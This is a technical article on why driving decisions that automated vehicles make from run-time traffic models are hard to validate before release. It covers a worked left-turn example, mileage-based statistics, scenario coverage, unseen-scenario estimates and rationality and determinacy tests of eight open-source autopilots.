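# Validating driving decisions made from models that an automated vehicle builds on the road

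## How a vehicle builds a model of traffic, and why that is hard to validate beforehand

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle under stated conditions without action by a human driver. While active, it handles all of the driving. UN News (2026), reporting on the global rules the United Nations adopted in June 2026, lists steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling as its tasks. The stated conditions (which roads, what weather, what speeds, day or night) make up the system's operational design domain. The draft UN rules emphasized the manufacturer's role in defining that domain, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

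Verification checks a product against its specification. If the specification calls for full braking force within 0.2 seconds, for example, a test bench can show whether the brakes comply. Validation checks whether the product is fit for its intended use. A product can meet its whole specification and still fail validation, because the people who wrote the specification left something out. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch count a system as valid if it bears no unreasonable risk to its users and to society. They use "verification" only for comparisons between descriptions that somebody could, at least in principle, write out in full.

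An automated vehicle drives from a run-time model, a representation of the current traffic situation and its possible futures, rather than from a description its engineers wrote in advance. This makes automated driving hard to validate, because the software builds the model on the road and replaces it several times a second, so nobody can inspect it before release. The model also has to describe a system of systems, which is a whole made up of independently controlled systems that affect one another, such as the vehicles, people and signals at a junction. In *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), the difficulty is that each component has only partial knowledge of its environment and pursues its own goals, yet the collective behaviour has to satisfy properties of the whole, such as the absence of collisions.

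Engineers divide traffic into scenarios for testing. A scenario consists of a road layout, such as a roundabout, and a sequence of states describing where the vehicle and other road users are and how fast they are moving from one moment to the next.

### What the manufacturer fixes and what forms on the road

At release, the manufacturer fixes the vehicle's model builder, which is the software and data the vehicle uses to model traffic. It includes the trained neural networks that turn camera images into labelled objects. It also includes the planning code, with the traffic rules it applies, the list of manoeuvres it considers for other road users, and the penalties it assigns to delay, discomfort and danger. Some vehicles also carry a detailed recorded map of the road, which the software merges with live perception (Sifakis, 2026, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*). A later update can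 replace any part of the model builder, but none of it changes as the vehicle drives.

The software forms everything else on the road and updates it each cycle: the objects it is tracking, the likely intentions of other road users, the ways the scene could develop, and a plan. In *Autonomics*, a call for a common engineering foundation for autonomous systems, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) divide this work into five functions. Perception extracts information from the sensors. Reflection uses that information to build and constantly update an integrated run-time model of the surroundings. Goal management selects the goals that matter in the current situation, and planning computes a course of action towards them. The fifth function, self-adaptation, adjusts the system's goals and planning over time through learning. In a vehicle that has it, parts that were fixed at release can change on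 the road, so any evidence gathered before release becomes outdated sooner.

In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an April 2024 seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues also describe this division, in which perception generates an internal model and decision functions plan from it.

A vehicle maintains several models at once. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* separates goals by how far ahead they reach. Keeping clear of nearby obstacles needs a detailed picture that the software builds in real time from sensor data. Preparing a manoeuvre also needs recorded information about road that the sensors cannot yet see. Choosing a route needs only a coarse map with traffic data. Most of the difficulty for validation is at the middle scale, a few seconds and a few dozen metres, where the outcome depends on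 what other people do next.

### One left turn

In this example, an automated vehicle has to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green, but oncoming traffic also has a green light and has the right of way. One car is approaching from the opposite direction. A delivery van has stopped in the cycle lane on that car's side of the road, just before the junction. The vehicle can't see a cyclist behind the van who is about to pull out around it and ride straight across the junction. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

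The vehicle first uses trained networks to turn raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. Here the list contains a car 48.2 metres from the point where the two paths cross, and a stationary van. It contains no cyclist. Even a flawless detector would not list a cyclist behind the van, because no light or laser pulse has reached the sensors from there.

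A single detection is noisy, so the software maintains a track for each object and revises it with every new measurement by Bayes' rule:

p(state | all measurements) ∝ p(new measurement | state) × p(state | earlier measurements)

A tenth of a second ago, the track put the car 50 metres away and closing at 12 metres per second, so it should now be 48.8 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The new measurement is 48.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If both errors follow a bell curve, the rule reduces to an average that weights each value in inverse proportion to its variance. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the prediction gets a weight of 0.2 and the measurement 0.8. The new estimate is 0.2 × 48.8 + 0.8 × 48.2 = 48.32 metres. Its standard deviation is about 0.45 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The calculation assumes, nearly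 always correctly, that the measurement belongs to this car and not to some other object, and that cars more or less hold their speed for a tenth of a second.

The builder estimates intentions in the same way, but from weaker data. Suppose it allows for two possibilities, that the oncoming driver carries on or gives way. Since the driver has the right of way, the starting probabilities are 0.9 for carrying on and 0.1 for giving way. Then the track shows the car slowing slightly. In the training data, drivers who carried on slowed that much one time in ten, and drivers who gave way did so six times in ten. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and scaling them to add up to one gives 0.6 for carrying on and 0.4 for giving way. But a driver might also slow for a right turn, a pothole or a cyclist. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations, so an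 explanation missing from the list gets zero, however well it fits.

The software next predicts joint futures, each of which is one combination of what everybody at the junction does. The probability of a joint future depends on what the vehicle does. For example, the chance that the driver gives way might be 0.4 while the vehicle stays behind its line and 0.7 once it starts to edge out, because most people would brake to avoid a crash. The software therefore has to make a separate prediction for each plan it is considering.

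Say that a second or two later the car has slowed almost to a standstill, and the probability that it will stay clear of a turning vehicle has risen to 0.99. The model can include the cyclist only as a guess, because the van blocks the view of the cycle lane shown on the map. A careful builder might assign a probability of 0.05 to somebody riding in the blocked stretch. Each plan then has four joint futures, depending on whether the car moves and whether the cyclist exists. An immediate turn is free of conflict in only one of them, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The probability of a conflict, in which somebody has to brake hard or swerve, is therefore 0.0595.

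The planner then selects the plan with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy its constraints. To calculate a plan's expected cost, it multiplies the probability of each future by the cost of that future and adds up the results. Sifakis likewise distinguishes invariant goals, which must hold at every moment (no collision), from transient goals, which the vehicle reaches and then drops (finish the turn). In this example, the constraint is that the probability of conflict must not exceed 0.02. A conflict has a cost of 100, waiting for the next gap has a cost of 6, and creeping forward two metres to look past the van has a cost of 2.

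| Plan | Expected cost with a possible cyclist (0.05) | Expected cost with no cyclist in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 5.95, and over the ceiling | 1.0 |
| Creep, look, then turn | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Wait for the next gap | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The 3.3 for creeping consists of 2 for the delay, 1 for the remaining risk from the car, and 0.3 for the one-in-twenty chance that a cyclist appears and the vehicle has to wait. The vehicle creeps if its model includes the cyclist. Otherwise it turns, in this scene into the cyclist's path. The detections, network weights and penalties are the same in both columns. The decision changes because of one hypothesis with a probability of five per cent, and whether that hypothesis stays in the model can depend on how much else is going on at the junction.

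### Ten road users

A computer can easily evaluate four joint futures, but the number grows quickly with more road users. If ten road users are at the junction and each can carry on, slow down or turn, a single plan has 3^10 = 59,049 joint futures. If each can change manoeuvre once during the turn, the number rises to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. At one microsecond per future, evaluating even the smaller number for one candidate plan takes about 0.06 seconds, more than half of a 0.1-second cycle.

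Sifakis describes the general structure as a prediction tree. The tree branches from the current state over the actions the vehicle controls, then from each result over all the actions its surroundings might take, then over the vehicle's actions again, and it grows exponentially with depth. Chess programs handle the same kind of tree by exploring selected branches to a limited depth, but chess has formal rules and an opponent who waits for the program's move. Traffic has no such rules or turns, and Sifakis notes that interactions between such a system and its environment are rarely ordered or synchronised.

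The planner therefore has to prune the futures it considers. It can predict only five seconds ahead, ignore everybody beyond 60 metres, keep only the twenty most likely futures, or drop every hypothesis below some threshold when the scene is crowded. Each of these relies on an assumption about the traffic at hand, such as that nobody beyond 60 metres matters in the next five seconds, which holds at some junctions and fails at others. Anyone can inspect the pruning rule in the code on release day, but not what it will discard at a particular corner on a wet day.

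Treating road users as independent greatly reduces the number of probabilities a model needs. For ten people with three manoeuvres each, it needs thirty instead of 59,049. In the left turn, however, this discards the best available evidence of a cyclist behind the van. The oncoming driver can see behind the van and may be slowing because of a cyclist. By the figures above, a driver slows like that with probability 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15 when there is no cyclist. If that probability is 0.8 when there is one, the observed slowing raises the probability of a cyclist from 0.05 to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.15), or about 0.22. In a model that treats the two as independent, it stays at 0.05. Such a model also interprets the slowing only as a sign that the driver is giving way to the vehicle, which makes the planner more willing to turn when it should be more cautious.

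### Drivers who react to the vehicle

Building and validating a model of traffic is harder because other road users react to the vehicle. If their movement did not depend on it, engineers could learn their habits once, from recordings, and reuse them. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how strong that dependence is in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*.

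The data come from 50 licensed drivers in New York City who drove in a virtual-reality simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. Each met an automated car at a four-way junction with yield signs, in scenarios where at least one of the two vehicles turned left. The automated car adjusted its speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. It had three driving styles: one always yielded, one never yielded, and one, called "contingent", used a neural network trained on encounters between two human drivers to decide when to yield and when to go.

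In game theory, a response map is a rule that gives one player's action as a function of both players' states. The term usually refers to the best response, but Broaddus and colleagues fit their map to what people did, whether or not it was best. The map predicts the driver's acceleration, on a scale from −1 to 1, as a constant plus a weighted sum of both vehicles' positions over the preceding three seconds, shifted by half a second for reaction time. They found the weights by least squares, separately for each combination of scenario, car style and who entered the junction first. Of the 42 combinations, 31 had enough trials to analyse.

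In 19 of the 31 cases, the fitted map showed drivers braking as the automated car came near, waiting while it crossed, and accelerating once it had gone, as one would expect. More importantly, the maps changed with the car's driving style. In one scenario, where the automated car entered the junction first, drivers braked as the yielding or the contingent car came close. They accelerated with the car that never yielded, apparently because it would be out of the way by the time they got there. In another scenario, where right of way was ambiguous, drivers facing the yielding car accelerated early, while drivers facing the other two held back.

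According to the abstract, responses "differ significantly", but the paper compares the maps by eye and reports no significance test. All 31 maps had a mean squared error below 1, against a possible maximum of 4, but a rule that always predicted zero would also stay at or below 1, because the scale runs from −1 to 1. The two largest errors, 0.63 and 0.59, come from a scenario that the text elsewhere lists as excluded. Because the groups depend on who entered first, a vehicle would have to know the outcome of an encounter before it could pick the right map.

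The paper's trial counts are better evidence. Across all scenarios, the human driver entered the junction first in 10 of 195 trials against the car that never yielded, 116 of 200 against the contingent car, and 151 of 199 against the car that always yielded. Much of this difference was built into the experiment, but the car that always yielded still went first in 48 trials, presumably because the human was also waiting. Broaddus and colleagues mention this standoff as a known failing of automated vehicles on real streets, which sometimes don't go when someone yields to them.

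This complicates validation because a model of how people drive near an automated vehicle depends on how that vehicle drives. If the manufacturer makes the planner a little more assertive in an update, the people around the vehicle will start to behave differently, and a prediction network that matched their behavior well before the update may match it less well afterward, even though the network has not changed.

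### The open context

Poddey and colleagues call such surroundings an open context. Their argument starts from a purpose (autonomous driving on a motorway), a context in which to fulfil it (German motorways in daytime), and a realisation (the actual machine). Nobody can describe any of the three completely. The context has infinitely many characteristics and interactions, and new ones keep appearing after release. The purpose rests on unstated expectations; people can usually say what the vehicle ought to do in a particular situation, but no one can list all the situations in advance. The realisation is a complex machine, which behaves in ways that do not follow obviously from its parts.

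Purpose, context and realisation also depend on one another. Metal structures along the road matter to a vehicle that relies on radar, while heat radiation may matter only to a vehicle with a thermal sensor. Engineers therefore cannot list the relevant conditions first and then build a vehicle to suit them, because the vehicle's design helps to determine which conditions are relevant. For the same reason, nobody can call a sample of test drives representative without considering the design, which determines the respects in which the sample must be representative. Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could sort every combination of purpose, context and realisation into valid and invalid. No one has such a sorting, which would reduce validation to verification, a check against an explicit boundary.

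Development therefore proceeds by simplification. A product idea becomes requirements, then a design, then code, and each step omits something based on assumptions that may be wrong. The resulting mismatch is called the deductive gap. Since each step works only from the result of the one before, a later step cannot restore what an earlier one lost. The term was applied to engineering documents, but the same problem arises in the left turn, where each round of simplification takes a tenth of a second. Once pruning has removed the cyclist from the run-time model, the planner cannot restore the cyclist, however carefully it is designed.

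Poddey and colleagues argue that the people who write the tests tend to have the same simplified picture of the world as the people who wrote the software. If neither group thought of a cyclist pulling out from behind a van, both the prediction module and the test suite will omit that case, and the tests will pass. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and rate it as worse than missing evidence because it looks like support. They recommend stating every assumption explicitly and monitoring it, before and after release, by means that do not share the model's limits.

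Harel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from computer science. They write that next-generation autonomous systems will have to work under conditions "unpredictable at the time of their development", because engineers have little control over the environment, new objects and events appear in it, and the number of combinations explodes. Their examples for road vehicles are cyclists weaving between road and pavement, a police officer's spoken or signalled instructions, a badly marked diversion, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop. Any of these can happen at the same time as any other. Harel and colleagues also emphasise, more than the Bosch paper does, that many conditions engineers can easily imagine have no adequate formal description and so cannot be put in a specification.

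Both papers, published in 2019, doubt that anyone could show once and for all, before release, that an automated vehicle is safe. Neither claims that such a vehicle cannot be safe, and Poddey and colleagues expressly aim for a system free of unreasonable risk, since they think one with no risk at all is out of reach. Automated vehicles have since come into use, and Broaddus and colleagues cite a figure of 400,000 trips a week for Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Those trips do not settle whether safety can be shown before release. Five years after the two papers, the seminar report by Troubitsyna and colleagues supports their doubt, describing the verification of decisions in situations that nobody could foresee as an unsolved challenge.

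### Builder, model, decision

Harel and colleagues give an example that shows why it matters whether a test checks the vehicle's model or only its behaviour. A delivery vehicle on a factory floor meets two posts that stand slightly further apart than its own width, and the engineers want to know whether it will drive between them or go round. It drives between them, which they count as correct. But the perception software may have misclassified one or both posts, in which case the vehicle made the right decision from a wrong model, for a reason that will not hold next time. A test that checks only where the vehicle went would pass it either way, so to tell the difference the engineers also need to record how the software classified the posts.

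Engineers can test the model builder before release because it already exists then, but testing only establishes how it performs on average. For example, across thousands of cases in which the builder assigned a probability of 0.05, as it did for a cyclist behind the van, someone should be there about one time in twenty. Engineers can check that against recordings, but they learn little from it about any one junction. Bad models can also occur often even when the averages are good. If one model in a million is badly wrong, a vehicle that builds ten models a second will build a bad one about every 28 hours of driving.

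A single run-time model exists for a fraction of a second, and it is hard to define what would make one correct. Some parts of it can be tested almost at once. If the track puts the oncoming car at 48.3 metres and the next measurement puts it at 40, something is wrong. But a single outcome can't confirm or refute a probability, so the 0.05 could be right whether or not a cyclist comes out from behind the van. The 0.22 that follows from reading the driver's behaviour properly is better only in the sense that a builder that does this will do better over many junctions.

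A driving decision can be sound even when the model behind it is wrong. Creeping forward to see past a van is acceptable whether or not there is a cyclist behind it, so people can check that decision without determining whether the vehicle's model was right about the cyclist. They still need assumptions about how fast a cyclist could emerge, how hard the vehicle can brake, and how much of the lane comes into view after two metres. These assumptions also form a model of the traffic. It is far cruder than the planner's, but people can write it down and debate it before the vehicle reaches the junction.

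## What testing before release can establish

The most direct way to test an automated vehicle is to drive it and count what goes wrong. A mileage count measures only outcomes, so nobody has to define a correct model of a junction. It doesn't test the model builder, the individual run-time models and the decisions separately. The main difficulty is the amount of driving required, which *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates for the American research organisation RAND.

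### Counting miles

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance λ of a death in every mile, independently of all other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − λ)^n, which is very nearly e^(−λn). A vehicle with an unacceptable rate can still get through n miles by luck. Testers who want at most a 5% chance of this need e^(−λn) to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

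American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This distance is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, divided by the 2013 death rate per mile. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's whole test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

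The 95% confidence means that a vehicle exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a vehicle that passes is safer than human drivers. The test also fails many vehicles that are safer. At the human rate, 275 million miles would produce three deaths on average. A vehicle twice as safe would average 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death. If one death occurs, the vehicle would need to reach a total of about 435 million miles without a second to provide the same confidence.

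Kalra and Paddock treat the mileage needed in a test with no failures as a lower bound. To estimate a death rate near that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a vehicle's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. If the improvement is only 5%, it would take 215 billion. Tests for less severe events need far less driving. Showing that a vehicle does no worse than the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the same test for reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't imply a low rate of deaths, since different errors may cause them.

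The human benchmark is also uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The blog Driverless Future objected in 2016 that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is fair because the formula assumes independent events, and two deaths in one car are not independent. With the blog's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, the required distance rises only slightly, from 275 million to about 300 million miles.

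The assumption that every mile is alike matters more. It holds only if the test roads resemble the roads where the vehicle will later drive and the vehicle doesn't change. A hypothetical vehicle might kill one person per million miles on streets with trams and no one elsewhere. If tram streets make up 0.1% of its test miles, they add 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which no feasible test would detect. In a new city where tram streets make up 10% of its miles, the same software would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

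A software change makes earlier test miles weaker evidence, even in the same city, because different software drove them. If the manufacturer updates the software monthly and restarts the count each time, a hundred vehicles cover about 1.8 million miles per version. Driving that far without a death shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 164 deaths per 100 million miles. Most updates change little, so discarding all the old miles is too strict. Deciding how many to keep requires an engineering argument about what changed, including how other drivers will respond to the new driving style, because the number can't be worked out from the mileage alone.

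Test vehicles usually carry a trained operator who takes over when something looks wrong. Engineers then have to simulate whether the vehicle would have crashed without the takeover, so part of the test-driving record comes from simulation.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, disputes RAND's starting point. Nobody builds a vehicle without precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose earlier evidence leaves a 10% chance that the vehicle is twice as deadly as human drivers and a 90% chance that it is ten times safer. By Bayes' rule, 10 million miles without a death reduce the 10% to 8.3%, and 100 million reduce it to 1.4%. With these invented figures, most of the confidence at the start of public service has to come from something other than miles driven.

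### Choosing scenarios

Because most miles are uneventful, scenario testing replaces them with short encounters that engineers select or generate, usually in simulation or on a closed track. The main standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, explains how the standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous. For example, a cyclist behind a van is an unknown hazardous scenario until an engineer thinks of it or a vehicle meets it. The scenario is then known, and a successful fix makes it no longer hazardous.

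The standard requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable (quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). It offers 16 methods for judging that risk, but according to the 2023 review, none of its methods or metrics gives the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability.

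Engineers often report coverage. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines scenario class coverage as the number of classes observed divided by the number in the engineers' classification. A classification with five road layouts, three kinds of weather and four manoeuvres by another vehicle has 60 classes, so recordings that contain 45 of them have 75% coverage. If the classification has no entry for parked vans, the recordings could reach 100% coverage without including a single cyclist hidden behind one.

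*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes two gaps that a single coverage percentage can hide. The driving data may not cover the whole operational design domain, and the scenarios may leave out some of what was recorded. Engineers can find the second gap by checking the scenarios against the recordings, but they need knowledge of the roads from another source to find the first.

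Even full coverage doesn't yield a crash rate, because it gives a class of situations that occurs daily the same weight as one that occurs once a decade. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses published test methods to show that individual tests can also pass bad drivers and fail good ones. A bad driver can pass by chance. If two cars approach a merge at the same speed and the zone of conflict extends 5 metres either side of it, they miss each other whenever their distances from the merge differ by more than 10 metres, even if one driver ignores the other car. A good driver can fail because the test requires something impossible. In one set of 1,109 simulated accidents, later analysis attributed every one to the scripted vehicles around the automated one. In another set, the scripted vehicles were at fault in 151 of 192 accidents.

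A count of failures can also overstate how many different failures testing has found. One generator produced 330 scenarios with 52 accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The others differed from these only in objects that didn't affect what the automated vehicle should do.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Some statistical methods account for categories of scenario that have not yet been observed. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to calculate how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a series. Here, the collector is a fleet and the cards are categories of motorway scenario. The researchers add an imaginary undiscovered category with a small probability p, then calculate how many scenarios the fleet must sample to observe every category,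 including that one, at a given confidence.

For a single category, this is the same as the mileage formula. Observing a category that makes up one scenario in 10,000 at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 scenarios. Observing all of a hundred such categories with the same confidence takes roughly 76,000. But the result only covers categories above a chosen frequency, and rarer ones can add up. Ten thousand types with a probability of one in a million each make up 1% of all driving.

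The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the total probability of all unseen types. Its formula is

probability that the next situation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / situations observed

Dividing the number of types of situation that a fleet has recorded exactly once by the total number of situations recorded gives an estimate of how often coming situations will be of a type absent from the record. The reason is that if one recorded situation is set aside, its type is missing from the rest only when that type occurred once. Repeating this for every situation gives the share whose type is missing from the rest. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 situations, and 400 types occurred exactly once. The estimate is 400 / 100,000, so about 0.4% of coming situations will be of a new type. A vehicle that meets a situation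 every ten seconds would then meet a new type about every 42 minutes.

The 0.4% is only a best estimate. One standard upper bound for a sample of fixed size n adds (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n) to the estimate, where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 2.0%. The bound is not valid if engineers check it repeatedly and stop testing at the first good result, because each check is another chance to get a good result by luck.

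In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a bound that stays valid when testers check it repeatedly. They picture a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. The gambler's money grows a little after each test without a new kind of failure and shrinks after each test with one. If the true chance is u or more, the bets are unfavourable on average, so if the gambler has made a lot of money at any point, that is evidence that the chance is below u. On records of AI coding agents at work, this bound was tighter than even the fixed-sample one. It applies to new kinds of failure, which are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know about than new kinds of traffic.

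Driving researchers seem to have made less use of the method. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing reasoning to sensing devices, and extends it from types never seen to types seen too rarely for reliable performance. It also identifies the main difficulty in applying the estimate to driving, which is deciding what counts as a type. If "left turn with one oncoming car" is a type, the record soon contains nearly every type. If details such as a van, a cycle lane or a wet road each create a new type, almost every situation occurs only once, and the estimated chance that the next one will be new approaches 100%. The estimate also assumes that the recordings are independent samples of future driving, but ten recordings from one junction in one afternoon are closer to one observation.

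More driving may not help much either. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if failures are triggered by a great many kinds of events, each very rare (a heavy tail), finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford. If the invented fleet recorded ten times as many situations, a million in all, 3,000 types might still have been seen only once, and the estimate would fall only from 0.4% to 0.3%.

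### Why a passed test should imply others

In all of these counts, a situation is considered covered once the vehicle has handled one like it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues question this inference and identify two properties an autopilot (their word for the driving software) needs before passing one test can show that it would pass similar ones.

An autopilot is called rational if passing a harder test implies passing easier ones of the same kind. For example, a rational autopilot that safely merges into a 40-metre gap should also manage a 60-metre gap. An autopilot is called determinate if passing a test of a manoeuvre implies passing it from every intermediate state along the way. If a determinate autopilot can brake to a stop from 30 metres per second, it should do equally well when the test starts at the point in that manoeuvre where the vehicle had slowed to 27.5 metres per second. Determinacy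 is weaker than determinism because the autopilot may choose among several ways to drive, but once it has chosen one, starting midway must lead to the same continuation.

The number of tests an engineer needs depends on these properties. A simple merge involves four quantities: the vehicle's distance from the conflict point, its speed, the distance of the arriving car and the free road beyond. At 20 values each, there are 160,000 combinations. For a rational autopilot, the hardest feasible case for each pair of starting distance and speed covers the easier ones, leaving about 400 tests. If the autopilot is also determinate, only the greatest starting distance matters, leaving 20 tests, one for each speed. Without either property, the engineer needs all 160,000 tests, and even those don't cover the values between the grid points.

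### The eight autopilots

Li and colleagues tested both properties on eight openly available autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL are modular, with separate components for perception, prediction and planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles most or all of the steps from sensor data to driving.

In every test, the automated vehicle has to give way to a car approaching on the priority road at the speed limit, while another car stands still beyond the point where the routes meet. Because the other cars have priority, the testers can script their movements without making them react to the automated vehicle. This makes the tests fair and easy to compute, but removes much of the interaction between vehicles that makes real traffic a system of systems.

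The vehicle can wait if it has room to brake. It can go safely if

TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a / v_l and B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f

x_e and v_e are the vehicle's distance from the conflict point and its speed, and x_a and x_f are the distances of the arriving and stationary cars from that point. TA is the time the vehicle needs to reach the point, VA its speed on arrival, and B the distance it then needs to stop. For example, a vehicle that starts from rest 10 metres away and takes 3 seconds arrives at about 6.7 metres per second, and needs about 4.4 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the other car is arriving at 15 metres per second, the hardest fair test places it 45 metres from the point and the stationary car 4.4 metres beyond the point. Any test with more room in both respects is easier, because every safe way of driving in the hardest test is still safe. Li and colleagues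 explored gaps around this boundary and left out cases in which the vehicle could pass without changing speed.

Several kinds of failure appeared in the tests. In a transition failure, the autopilot goes when the gap is slightly too small, near the boundary between waiting and going. In an irrational failure, it passes a harder test but fails an easier one. In an irrationally cautious case, it waits when conditions are right for going. From some starting states, some autopilots failed whatever the gap, either by never proceeding or by driving unsafely. In the table, percentages are shares of test cases, and fractions are shares of starting states with this last kind of failure.

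| Autopilot | Merge at a yield sign | Lane change | Junction with yield signs | Junction with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | transition 0.8%, overcautious 12.7% | transition 29.4%, irrational 3.9% | transition 55.4% | transition 27.9% |
| Autoware | transition 18.0% | never proceeds 4/4 | transition 61.2% | transition 16.7% |
| Carla | transition 9.0% | transition 17.5%, never proceeds 2/4 | transition 47.5% | never proceeds 2/4 |
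| LGSVL | transition 31.5% | transition 10.5% | transition 58.1% | unsafe 4/4 |
| InterFuser | transition 5.1%, irrational 1.7% | transition 12.5%, irrational 3.8% | transition 65.5% | transition 6.7% |
| MILE | transition 9.5% | never proceeds 2/2 | transition 60.3% | transition 16.0%, irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | transition 6.8%, irrational 4.2% | never proceeds 2/2 | transition 71.5% | never proceeds 2/2 |
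| LMDrive | transition 2.5%, irrational 4.9% | never proceeds 2/2 | unsafe 2/2 | unsafe 2/2 |

Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, five of the eight tested, were irrational in at least one case. The testers deliberately chose gaps near the limit, so the high transition figures don't mean that Transfuser would crash at 71.5% of junctions. LMDrive's results are less certain because the table lists unsafe behaviour from both starting states at yield-sign junctions, while the paper's text counts one of the two and mentions wrong turns at both kinds of junction.

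The autopilot LMDrive behaved irrationally in one test. It merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although merging ahead of the first car would also have put it ahead of the second. In earlier work, the same group found autopilots that passed a test but failed it after the testers rotated the whole scene on the map.

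Determinacy was worse, with none of the eight determinate when accelerating and only LGSVL determinate when braking. In one run, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 metres from a junction at 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of a car 27.6 metres away. After 2.7 metres it had reached 6.3 metres per second, and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from those values, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the cars collided. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when a test began at that speed than when it had braked to that speed from 30. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres.

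Some of the non-determinacy may come from describing the state by position and speed alone. A vehicle already braking hard and one that has just begun to brake are in different states, even at the same place and speed. At 27.5 metres per second, 26 metres is just under a second of travel, about what one would expect if the brakes need time to reach full force. An engineer would still need to test both cases, since a pedestrian can step out at either moment.

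Li and colleagues conclude that present test methods cannot provide strong guarantees, and that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. For determinacy, they suggest building each manoeuvre by repeatedly applying one fixed rule to the current state. Braking at a constant rate has this property automatically. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end network. Their target is about 10^−8 failures per hour. Sifakis, a co-author, repeated this target in 2026 and called it currently impossible with AI components. By the zero-failure formula, a hundred vehicles would have to drive continuously for over 340 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

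Passing a test is weak evidence that the vehicle will make acceptable decisions from the next model it builds on the road. In the test, the vehicle made acceptable decisions from only one sequence of models. One more car at the edge of the scene can change that sequence, for instance by pushing a hypothesis out of a crowded model. The extra car may change the model a lot even if the safe way to drive stays the same. Rationality and determinacy would let an engineer infer from one sequence to others, but without them the engineer needs either far more tests or a proof that covers the whole class of situations.

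### Commercial fleets

The failure percentages for the eight autopilots almost certainly don't carry over to commercial passenger fleets. Li and colleagues ran open systems in simulation, and the end-to-end ones are research networks that their makers trained largely in the Carla simulator. A company that carries paying passengers has more data and more engineers, and can set stricter limits on when its vehicles go. Its vehicles may decline every tight gap, which would prevent most transition failures but add some waiting. If a fleet misjudged half of its close merges, the news would also soon report it.

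The absence of rationality and determinacy is harder to dismiss. A low crash rate does not establish either property, because a fleet can be safe on average and still behave inconsistently in two nearly identical scenes. Commercial planners also combine learned components with separate routines for different manoeuvres, and Li and colleagues expect problems in such designs. Apollo, which showed both irrational failures and irrational caution, comes from Baidu, a Chinese company that also runs a robotaxi service, though Apollo's open code may differ from the code the fleet uses.

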